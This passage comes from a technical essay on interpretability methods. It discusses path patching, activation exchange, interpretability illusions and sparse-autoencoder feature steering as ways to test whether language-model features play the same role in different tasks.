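4. Run the recipient prompt once more with the sender at its normal value and the receiver set to its new output. Let the rest of the model respond, and measure the logits.

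In the last pass, the experimenter changes only the receiver's output, so any effect on the logits must have passed from the sender through the receiver.

When the sender is an autoencoder feature, the third pass is simple because the residual stream is a sum. The experimenter adds $(z_j^D - z_j^R)\,d_j$ to the receiver's input and leaves every other part's input unchanged. If the receiver is an attention head, she can change only the input to its query, which tests whether the feature affects where the head attends, or only the input to its values, which tests whether the feature affects the information the head copies.

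Here is an invented result for one feature in two tasks, measured as the change in the correct answer's logit:

| Route | Copying | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| All routes together | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Through head P | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Through head Q | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary patching would give only the first row, where the tasks look identical. The other rows show that different heads read the feature in the two tasks. If head P had carried most of the effect in both, the experimenter would have direct evidence that the same later part reads the signal, which is half of premise 4. To test the other half, she would make the feature the receiver and see which earlier parts feed it. The effects of separate routes need not add up to the total, since later layers can respond differently to combined changes than to each change alone.

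Patching results also depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Merullo and colleagues patched paths between attention heads but let the MLPs recompute in every pass. A path they found from one head to another may therefore run through MLPs between them, and the two tasks could use those MLPs differently.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. They studied attention heads because autoencoder features were not yet in common use, but their results show unusually clearly how a component being active in a task differs from it being useful to that task.

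The first task is indirect object identification, which includes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In one prompt, Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at school, and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Matthew". The model ranked the right name above the other on all 1,000 prompts. In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. It also includes an earlier question and answer as an example. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

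In the names task, one group of heads detects that "Robert" has appeared twice. Three "inhibition" heads use this information to make later heads attend less to "Robert". A group of "mover" heads then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. A "negative mover" head also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, in this case "Robert".

The colour task begins and ends in much the same way. Some heads detect that the object in the question also appeared in the list, and mover heads copy a colour from the list to the output. Between these steps, the model relies on "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. They pass on which object the question asks about, which directs the mover heads' attention towards a position rather than away from one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, close to a random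 choice among three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in those layers in the same way left accuracy at about 50 percent.

Of the 32 heads that were important to at least one task, 25 (78 percent) were important to both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover were important only to the names task, and three content gatherers were important only to the colour task.

Merullo and colleagues also analysed two less similar tasks, whose overlap with the original tasks is a more useful baseline than chance. In one, the model must give a plausible end year for an event that began in, say, 1732. Only 3 of the 18 parts important to this task were also important to the names task, and 4 to the colour task. In the other, the model must name a country's capital. Of the 16 parts important to this task, four, all mover heads, were also important to both original tasks. The model therefore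 uses part of the same readout for capitals as for names and colours, although it finds the capital mostly through MLPs in the early layers.

The 78 percent figure is limited evidence of overlap by itself because it depends on a cutoff for which heads count as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they don't have a full solution to measuring overlap. In larger versions of GPT-2, they compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in XL did the same kind of work in both tasks.

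### Active, used, and able

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but were not among its important heads. They attended to the listed colours and to the answer in the example, much as they attend to the repeated name in the other task. But they spread their attention over all the colours without favouring the wrong ones, so their output was mostly noise. Replacing it with their output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 percent, when it should have made the answer worse if the model depended on it. The negative mover was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt.

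Merullo and colleagues then asked what would happen if these heads received better information. On each colour prompt, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. These were the results:

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
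| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. However, the increase in accuracy is not the best evidence for a shared role, because the experimenters had to know the answer to choose the wrong colours. A head that suppresses whatever it attends to is almost certain to help when it is made to attend to those colours.

The mover heads are a better test because the experimenters had not changed them directly. If the inhibition heads work as they do in the names task, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose slightly. Their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. Across all the heads the experimenters had not forced, those that originally had the most direct effect on the answer also tended to gain the most, with a rank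 correlation of 0.69. A useful further test would be to force other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours and see whether the mover heads respond similarly.

The inhibition heads are active in both tasks. They improve the model's performance in the names task but not in the colour task, where replacing their output helps slightly. Given the right input, they can still perform the same function in the colour task. Evidence for one of these three claims doesn't establish the others.

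For an autoencoder feature, the first claim is premise 1. Premise 2 is harder to match to one of the other claims, because it says only that changing the feature changes the model's performance. Forcing the inhibition heads to attend elsewhere changed performance greatly, so the heads literally satisfy premise 2, although the model's ordinary success on colour prompts doesn't depend on them. An experimenter should therefore say whether she is claiming that the model uses the feature in a task or that the feature could work there. Ablating the feature during an ordinary run tests whether the model uses it, while a successful exchange may show only that it could work.

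### An addition feature in unexpected places

In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, researchers at the company reported a feature that is active in many contexts. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the sum and, in parallel, works out its last digit. For the last digit, it uses a feature that is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature works like an entry in an addition table, activating other features that make the model produce a number ending in 5.

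The same feature is also active on texts that contain no addition sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute when a measurement ended. Earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another is a table of costs, where adding about $9,000 to $26,880 gives a figure that begins with 35. A third is a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

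All three look like addition, but the researchers did not test them equally thoroughly:

| Context | Evidence that the model uses an addition feature |
|---|---|
| Astronomical table | The feature is active where the sum would end in 5 |
| Table of costs | The feature is active where the sum would end in 5 |
| Journal citation | An attribution graph and interventions |
| Computing (4 + 5) * 3 | An attribution graph, for the features that add 4 and 5 |

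An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer on one prompt. It is a more specific hypothesis than a list of active features, but it can miss important connections. In another example from the article, the graph did not show a crucial interaction between two groups of features, apparently because the interaction worked by changing where attention heads attend, which these graphs do not capture.

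The interventions on the citation support the hypothesis more strongly. When the researchers suppressed the 6-and-9 feature, the model predicted a different year. Most of the effect came through later features for sums and outputs, as expected from the arithmetic explanation. They then replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the last digit should change from 5 to 8, and the model changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is close to an exchange test, because a feature the researchers understood from arithmetic had the predicted effect in a citation when many other outcomes were possible.

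For the two tables, we only have evidence that the feature is active. Its interpretation is plausible because it fires exactly where adding the numbers would help, but that supports only premise 1. The inhibition heads were also active in sensible places in the colour task, but they did not help the model.

In the calculation (4 + 5) * 3, the features that add 4 and 5 appear to push the model towards answering "9" and also to activate features that use 9 as a step towards the correct answer, 27. Features that detect an unfinished calculation seem to make the second effect prevail. If the graph is right, the same features can supply a final answer in one context and an intermediate result in another, so an experimenter who measured only the logit of "9" would conclude that they have different roles in the two contexts.

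The researchers also exchanged features between languages, using a task that Claude 3.5 Haiku can do in English, French and Chinese: completing "The opposite of 'small' is" or its equivalent. The researchers took features related to heat from an English prompt about "hot" and substituted them for the features related to size in all three languages. In each language, the model then gave an opposite of "hot" in that language. This suggests that the features represent a meaning rather than an English word, and that later parts of the model express that meaning in the language of the prompt.

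In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym". The swap worked in all three languages, but the answer changed only when the synonym features were set to around four times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times. A pure exchange would use the original activation. Using several times that value is a form of steering, and it gives weaker evidence about what the model normally does with the features.

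### When tasks share only the way they answer

The capitals task showed that two tasks can use the same mover heads but find their answers in different ways. This is a general problem for transfer experiments. If both tasks end with a choice between the same two words, an intervention may transfer because it affects how the model produces those words.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) encountered this problem in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, a study of how models weigh evidence. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open language model, long strings of the letters B and C in varying proportions and measured how the proportions changed its preference between "yes" and "no". The prompts had no correct answer. The researchers then used both ablation and patching to select eight of the model's 384 attention heads for their influence on that preference.

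Next, they tested the same heads on a task in ordinary language. The prompt contains sixteen reports about something that can be in one of two states, and the model has to say whether more of them support one state than the other. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open". The prompts balance these wordings so that counting the words "open" and "closed" doesn't reveal the answer. Without interventions, the model answered correctly 77.2 percent of the time.

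| Eight heads ablated | Loss of accuracy on the reports |
|---|---|
| Selected on the reports task | 15.2 points |
| Selected on strings of letters | 8.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The heads chosen using strings of letters had about ten times the effect of the random heads, even though no natural-language reports were used to choose them. With loss of accuracy as the score, the transfer formula gives 7.4/14.4, or 0.51. Li and colleagues calculate a similar ratio from their ablation and patching measures and get 0.555. In a later experiment on three models, ablating heads chosen using strings of letters lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points, although each model's heads were chosen with a single random seed.

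This shows that some of the same heads affect both tasks, but the researchers did not exchange activations between the tasks. Although they reused heads from the other task in the later experiment, the values they patched into runs on the reports came from other runs on the reports.

It also leaves open what the heads do. They might help the model compare amounts of evidence, or help it turn any preference into "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish these explanations.

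Some of their other results suggest that the answer words matter. They selected heads on letter strings with "various" and "successful" as the possible answers, then tested those heads on the same prompts with other pairs of words. With "yes" and "no", ablating these heads removed 77 percent of the effect of the letter counts, compared with 81 percent for newly selected heads. With "cat" and "dog", it removed 38 percent, compared with 64 percent for newly selected heads. Across 256 pairs of answer words and four ways of ordering the letters, the original heads met the researchers' standard for strong reuse in 6 percent of cases. If the heads only compared evidence, changing the answer words should make less difference.

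An experimenter could separate the two explanations by patching, because the reports task includes each question in both directions. Suppose the donor's reports mostly support "open", and its question is whether more of them support "closed" than "open". The recipient's reports mostly support "closed", and its question is whether more of them support "open" than "closed". The correct answer to both questions is "no". The experimenter then patches the heads' outputs from the donor into the recipient. The recipient's answer should change to "yes" if the outputs carry the state with more support, and stay "no" if they carry the answer word.

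The same principle applies when the donor activation comes from letter strings, as long as she chooses prompts where transferring the evidence would lead to a different output than transferring the answer word. The experiment with months and sums met this condition, because a shared representation of the answer would have made the model output a month name, but it output a number.

### Routes that the model does not normally use

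A successful exchange faces another objection. The patch may change the answer by switching on a route that the model never uses when it does the task by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a small invented network. It receives a number $x$ and has three hidden units, which take the values

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x)$$

The output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, so it always equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first changes with the input, but its weight in the output is zero. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

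Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. Patching the first unit has no effect because the output ignores it, and patching the second has no effect because it is zero in both runs. Patching both together also leaves the output at 1. But an experimenter could patch a single direction that combines the two units equally. The donor and recipient differ by 4 along the first unit. The patch adds half of this difference to each unit, so the recipient's hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the experimenter had patched the direction that carries the input.

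This direction combines a unit that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but doesn't vary. Makelov and colleagues call the result of patching along such a direction an interpretability illusion, because the patch creates a signal that the network wasn't using.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Using DAS, they looked for one direction in the hidden activity of an MLP that would make the model choose the wrong name. They measured the reduction in the logit difference between the two names:

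| What they patched in the MLP | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that later layers can't read | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it had a large harmful effect. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that could not affect any later layer. If the direction had simply represented where the names were, removing that part should not have mattered.

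The paper doesn't reject subspace patching, but it recommends testing how a direction works in the circuit before treating a successful patch as an explanation. Patching a direction learned in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7 percent, and with the corresponding part removed, the reduction was still 127.5 percent. Further tests of how this direction works in the circuit supported the view that it faithfully represents the position of the names.

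In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network shows why a definition is hard to give. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we describe its hidden activity with a different set of axes, the supposedly illusory direction takes the place of the one the network actually uses. In an MLP, one can also think of a dormant route as two active routes whose effects cancel. On that view, the learned direction does carry information about the names, and the patch disturbs the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation because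 their results suggest that such directions exist in almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't require settling this dispute. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's activity at one place, and let $w$ be the slope of the output with respect to that activity. If $P$ selects the part that the experimenter patches, then to a first approximation

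$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top P\Delta + w^\top (I - P)\Delta$$

The effect of patching the whole is therefore the sum of the effects of patching the chosen part and patching the rest. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, patching the mixed direction changes the output by +4 and patching the rest of the first two units changes it by −4, so patching both units leaves the output unchanged. In the MLP from GPT-2 Small, the approximation implies that patching the rest of the layer would have an effect of about −55 percentage points.

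Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the usual form of DAS tends to find such parts, because its training keeps rewarding larger effects. On one standard set of tasks, its directions typically score two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training to target the effect of replacing the entire input. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching any learned part.

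Patching the whole state between different tasks could change the output for reasons unrelated to addition. A patch from "6+8=" into a month question would carry the sum, but it might also carry the information that the answer should be a number. It is cleaner to first patch the whole state between two prompts within each task and use the result as that task's reference for the learned part. The learned part can then be exchanged between tasks.

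The objection applies to the months experiment, because Feucht and colleagues used the form of DAS that rewards larger effects. But a dormant route seems unlikely to explain all their results. It would have to convert the right sum to the right month, even though the training included no transfer between addition and months. The ablations are also harder to explain this way, because accuracy fell sharply when they removed activity that the model normally produces.

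Autoencoder features should be less prone to the problem, because they are trained for accurate reconstruction, without regard to the effect of patching. They can still have it, because the encoder reads a feature's activation from one direction and the decoder writes it along another. The activation could therefore track something that has no effect on later layers, while the feature's direction $d_j$ changes something that they use. Patching can also introduce a feature where it would normally be absent. If a feature's activation is zero on every translation prompt and the experimenter sets it to 5, a value taken from copying, any effect comes from a route that the model wasn't using for translation.

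An experimenter can compare insertion with removal to test whether a feature normally affects a task or only can when its activation is patched in. If inserting the feature's activation from copying strongly changes the translation, but ablating the feature in ordinary translation runs does nothing, the feature can probably affect translation but normally doesn't. The experimenter should also check whether the inserted value is within the feature's usual range on translation prompts. Path patching can then show whether the effect passes through parts the model ordinarily uses to translate, or through parts whose ablation leaves its translations unchanged.

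## Whether steering the feature moves both tasks in the same way

Patching limits the experimenter to activations that occurred in another run, while steering lets her choose the strength. She can therefore test a feature whose activation is nearly the same on every prompt, or always zero in one of the tasks, and see how its effect grows as she increases the strength. But an ordinary run may never reach the strength she chooses, so steering shows what a feature can do to a task, which may be more than it normally does.

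In the earlier example of a unit with a threshold, the feature's normal contribution of 0.8 raises the unit's output in copying but not in translation. Doubling that contribution to 1.6 raises the output from 0.5 to 1.3 in copying and from 0 to 0.6 in translation, so steering changes the unit's output in both tasks.

### Adding and clamping

Experimenters mostly steer in one of two ways. They add a fixed amount $c$ of the feature's direction to the residual stream, or they clamp the feature's activation to a fixed value $v$:

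$$h'_{\text{add}} = h + c\,d_j, \qquad h'_{\text{clamp}} = h + (v - z_j)\,d_j$$

On a single prompt, clamping a feature's activation $z_j$ to $v$ is the same as adding $v - z_j$. Across two tasks, clamping and adding can differ a great deal. Suppose the feature's activation is 6 in copying and 1 in translation. Clamping it to 4 lowers it by 2 in copying and raises it by 3 in translation, so a feature with the same role in both tasks would seem to have opposite effects. Adding 3 raises the activation in both tasks, to 9 in copying and 4 in translation, but the feature may never normally reach 9. Adding is safer for comparing tasks, provided the experimenter also reports the resulting activations.

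The same $c$ can also be large relative to one residual-stream vector and small relative to another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at the layers they steered. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so adding a vector of length 10 is a considerable push in the Llama model and a negligible one in the Qwen model. The Qwen figure is for the prompt, and the average over the words the model generated was only about 840. If copying and translation prompts differ in format, their vectors may differ in length too, so the experimenter should report $c$ as a fraction of the average length in each task.

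### A design for two tasks

She steers the feature up and down at several strengths, at the same position in copying and in translation. She repeats this with a random direction of the same length and measures how much each push damages the model's predictions on unrelated text. In the invented results below, the middle columns give the change in the logit difference, and the last gives the rise in the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

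| Amount added | Copying | Translation | Random direction, average of both tasks | Loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.01 |
| −2 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| +2 | +0.9 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| +4 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| +16 | −3.1 | −2.9 | −2.2 | +1.40 |

With weaker steering, the feature's effect on copying changes sign with the steering direction and is at least five times its effect on translation. She would have missed this difference if she had tried only +16, where the effects on both tasks are large and nearly equal. At that strength, a random direction does almost as much harm, and the model can no longer predict ordinary text.

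A single strength can also be too weak to show an effect. In a nine-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7 percent of the features tested at layer 20, and 46 percent at layer 36, did not respond at any strength in the range. If steering a feature affects copying but not translation, the translation prompts may just need stronger steering.

When the model writes whole passages, damage from steering is easy to miss. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, the usual automatic check looks for very short outputs and for one word or character repeated many times in a row. In one of their experiments, it flagged none of the steered texts, although the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level and every text repeated phrases. Checking how probable the steered text is under the unsteered model doesn't help much, because repetitive text is easy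 to predict. They recommend measuring the variety of words directly.

Their results also show that a random direction is a weak control. In the Llama model, they pushed one feature down hard while the model wrote recipes and practical instructions. The check flagged 12.5 percent of the texts, and the variety of words fell to 0.27 of normal. With random directions of the same length, the check flagged no texts, and variety stayed at 0.90 of normal. A feature can therefore have a much larger effect than a random direction just because it disrupts the model's output more. As with ablation, other features that are active on the same prompts make a stricter control.

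### Grammar in several languages

The most favourable evidence for a shared role comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, which learned mostly from English text, and Aya 23 8B, which learned from text in 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activity on a sentence. They then used the gradient method to find the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

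The sets of features for the same concept overlapped between languages by up to 50 percent. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Features for two different grammatical values, such as masculine and plural, overlapped by only 13.9 percent on average.

Ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61 percent, which is close to chance. Ablating only the quarter of these features that were influential in the most languages lowered it to 64 percent. These ablations show where the information is, but not how the model uses it, because the probes are not part of the model and read the same layer as the autoencoder, so no later layer was involved.

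The steering experiment did involve the later layers. The model translated sentences between English and French, German or Turkish while the researchers clamped a single feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for it. They picked one feature per concept by hand. To score the result, they fed the steered and unsteered translations back into the model without intervention and checked whether the probe now gave a different label. They used 64 examples for each setting.

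A single feature was often enough to change the grammar of a translation, for example from present to past tense, but for some concepts it often was not. Probes for the concepts not being targeted rarely changed their labels, which is good evidence that the grammar was not disrupted more generally.

On more natural sentences, some interventions failed and others produced nonsense. The researchers had to tune the strength of each intervention separately for each concept and language, and the strengths that worked were usually outside the feature's observed range. They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on what the model wrote.

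The study provides good evidence for a shared representation. It also supports a shared role, if we describe that role broadly as changing one grammatical property of the translation, but the role may not be equally strong in every language because the strengths had to be tuned for each. The study doesn't test for a shared mechanism, because the researchers did not trace the connections that turn the same signal for "plural" into "were", "sind" and "değiller". The model might use the same later heads for all three languages or a different set for each.

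### Features that detect a task and features that carry it out

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind in-context learning in Gemma 1 2B. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out what to do from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model should answer "slow". The study used 23 tasks, such as translating words, giving antonyms and naming capitals.

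Kharlapenko and colleagues started from earlier work on "task vectors". If an experimenter averages the model's activity at the arrows over many antonym prompts and adds the average to its activity on a prompt with no examples, the model tends to give an antonym. Kharlapenko and colleagues broke these vectors down into features. They adjusted the amount of each feature to make the model perform the task as well as possible, with a penalty that pushed unneeded features to zero.

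This gave them what they call task-execution features, which in ordinary text are most active just before the model completes the task. An antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In the example prompts, about 90 percent of these features' activation was on the arrows. They also found task-detection features, which are active once an example is complete. About 97 percent of the activation of task-detection features was on the examples' answers.

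When the researchers ablated a task's detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the activation of its execution features fell substantially. This effect was unusually weak in two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. A detection feature and an execution feature can therefore both be active on the same antonym prompt, the first recognising the examples and the second helping to produce the answer.

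To see which features affected more than one task, the researchers steered with one execution feature at a time on prompts without examples and measured how much the model's loss on each task improved. Most features helped exactly one task. The main exceptions were features that helped several closely related tasks, such as translating into English from different languages. The translation tasks seemed to share a general translation feature and use another feature to indicate the language. Detection features transferred between tasks in much the same way.

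The researchers processed the results in a way that makes the features look somewhat more task-specific. They treated harm to a task as no effect, scaled the results within each task, and set anything below 0.2 on that scale to zero. Suppose a feature reduces the loss by 50 percent on antonyms and by 8 percent on plurals, and the best feature for plurals reduces it by 50 percent. The effect on plurals is then scaled to 0.16 and disappears from the chart. The researchers also provide a version without this processing.

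The sharing among translation tasks may have a simpler explanation. A prompt with no examples gives the model almost no information about the task. The correct answers for French, Spanish and Italian words are all English words, so a feature that only made English answers more likely would lower the loss on all three tasks, even if it did not help find the right translation. Testing whether steering raises the probability of the correct English word more than that of other English words would help to separate the two explanations.

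Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested ordinary prompts with examples. They ablated the most important features for one task until the performance measure fell from its normal value of 1 to 0.3, then measured how much performance dropped on the other tasks. The damage was again mostly confined to the original task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. This shows that the model normally uses features that related tasks have in common. But they typically had to ablate several hundred features to cause that much damage, so the result applies to sets of features and not to any single feature.

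### Input features and output features

An analyst who looks for features active in two tasks selects them by what activates them, and features selected this way are often poor at steering. Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but almost no effect on the output tokens they were supposed to promote. Features in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

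One early feature was active on the word "primary". It had no recognisable effect at moderate strengths on a text that began "She saw", but at a high strength it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature, which was not active on the words it promoted, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but when its strength was too high, the model wrote only "hair".

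The early feature's effect depends on what later layers predict will follow the word "primary". In two tasks with different continuations, it could promote quite different tokens while supplying the same information. The late feature is more likely to promote the same words in both tasks, but that would only show that it belongs to a shared readout. Arad and colleagues measured output scores on a single neutral prompt, so the scores don't show whether either feature behaves consistently across tasks.

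Selecting features by output score improved steering. With the strictest cutoff, the average number of target words per text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features whose activation correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. A feature that stands out in both copying and translation may therefore have little steering effect on either.

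### When steering changes every task

If steering a feature changes the model's output on both tasks, the experimenter still can't conclude that the feature has the same role in both, because steering it might change everything the model writes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found such a feature in the Llama model, linked to a particular vocabulary for talking about AI and science. Some of their prompts asked the model about itself, such as what question fascinates it, and others asked for practical instructions, such as a recipe for tomato soup. When they turned the feature down, the share of answers to the personal questions using this vocabulary fell from 97 to 40 percent. Turning it up brought the vocabulary into 50 to 80 percent of the practical instructions, where it had been absent. The texts remained as varied as usual, so the steering had not simply damaged the model's output in general.

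Steering one feature changed both kinds of text consistently. But the model normally writes recipes without any of this vocabulary, so this is no evidence that it uses the feature to write them. The feature changes the tone, and would probably do so in a letter or a joke too. To rule out such an effect, the experimenter should measure whether steering improves or worsens performance on each task and, as with ablation, include an unrelated third task.

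The researchers also examined three features of the Qwen model linked to philosophy, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them by a moderate amount left the practical instructions intact, but suppressing all three by that amount emptied some of the instructions of content. One recipe, for instance, kept its headings but listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". By a strict test, 7 of 72 outputs contained such placeholder text, compared with none of 360 when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, and 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

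They conclude that the features can replace one another but that the model needs at least some of them. If so, steering one feature at a time would miss their role, just as ablating one at a time can. The same features could also matter for recipes, where their labels would give an analyst no reason to look, and that would be a more surprising kind of sharing than a change of tone.

But the evidence for it is limited. Only about a tenth of the outputs contained placeholders, and the five other sets caused more repetition and similar breakdowns than the original three. At one of the strengths tested in the Llama model, suppressing a single feature with a push of about the same size caused nearly as much damage as suppressing three, so the size of the push may explain part of the effect. The researchers also subtracted a fixed amount from the stream, regardless of how active the features were.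 An autoencoder feature can't have a negative activation, so this may have removed more of a feature than was present. Setting all three features to zero would be a better test of whether the model needs them.

### Strengths the model never reaches

A feature can even change its apparent role as the strength increases. The Qwen feature linked to disclaimers got its label from texts in which the model says that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or emotions. On questions about the model's identity, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured how often such disclaimers appeared:

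| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer when the feature was turned up to +500, which should not happen if the feature simply produced them. The model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. The researchers interpret this as a second behaviour of the same direction, with the label describing only its effect near the feature's normal strength. But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and low variety, compared with 89 without steering, so much of this second behaviour is hard to separate from damage from steering.

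A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a clearer case. Subtracting 200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent. Word variety stayed at 98 percent of normal, but fell to 36 percent when the researchers subtracted 400. They don't know how common such switches are. An automatic screen of 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case, but steering most of those features made the text repetitive before a second coherent behaviour could appear.

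For copying and translation, a match at one steering strength can mislead. At +500, the feature might produce the same unnatural behaviour in both tasks, even if its effects differ at strengths that normally occur in the model. A mismatch can also mislead, because the same push might take the feature past a point where its effect changes in one task but not in the other. As with patched values, the experimenter should check the feature's usual range in each task and give most weight to effects within it.

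### Different effects behind the same score

The remaining difficulty is that steering can have different effects in two tasks and still get the same score. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a success whenever the probe's label changed. Their probes add up the activity over all the words of a sentence, so a plural noun and a plural verb could each change the label. If steering changed the noun in Turkish and the verb in German, both would count as successes, even though the feature had different effects. Accuracy is even less informative, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong.

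Looking at all the logits makes these differences visible, and they turn out to be large in some models even without a change of task. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models by adding one unit of the feature's direction at the last token. The passages came from Wikipedia and included some on which the feature was strongly active and some on which it was not active at all. For each passage, Duan compared the change in the logits with the feature's average change and took the absolute value of the cosine. The following averages come from groups of features that Duan tested on new passages:

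| Model | Average similarity to the feature's mean effect |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 to 0.21 |

Individual effects are more similar to their average than to each other. If all the effects have the same length and none points away from the average, a similarity of 0.2 to the average implies an average cosine of only 0.2², or 0.04, between pairs of passages. For Pythia, the average between pairs is at least 0.64. In the two larger models, then, the same steering usually changes the logits in quite different directions from one passage to the next. This pattern, like the ablation effects that Hoang and colleagues measured, could still come from a feature that follows a single simple rule but acts on different words each time.

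The comparison between models calls for some caution, because the four autoencoders also differ in design and one unit of steering strength is not the same relative push in every model. Still, an experimenter who steers a Llama or Gemma feature and sees accuracy change on both tasks shouldn't assume that the underlying logit changes are alike. She should compare the logit changes at each strength, using the similarity within each task as the reference, as for ablation.

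Duan also tried to predict which features would be cleaner to steer, using properties such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and which features it often fires with. In Llama, the features predicted to be cleaner disturbed fewer later features for the same effect on the logits, 0.21 per unit compared with 0.28. But their effects were no more consistent across passages, with an average similarity of 0.220 compared with 0.212. Selecting features this way did improve consistency in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the most useful property differed between models, so a rule that works in one may not help in another.

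## From a shared feature to a shared mechanism

Suppose a feature passes every test so far. It is active in both copying and translation, the model uses it in both, and changing it has the same effect in both. Premise 4 can still be false, because the tasks may differ in what activates the feature, what uses its output, and how much they depend on it.

In the path-patching example, different heads read the same feature in the two tasks. Different earlier parts could likewise feed it.

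A feature can also have equal effects in two tasks but account for very different shares of the logit difference. Suppose ablating the feature reduces the logit difference by 1.5 in both copying and translation. If the logit difference is normally 2 in copying and 10 in translation, the feature supplies 75 percent of it in copying but only 15 percent in translation. Understanding the feature would then explain most of how the model copies but little of how it translates.

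### The same parts with different connections

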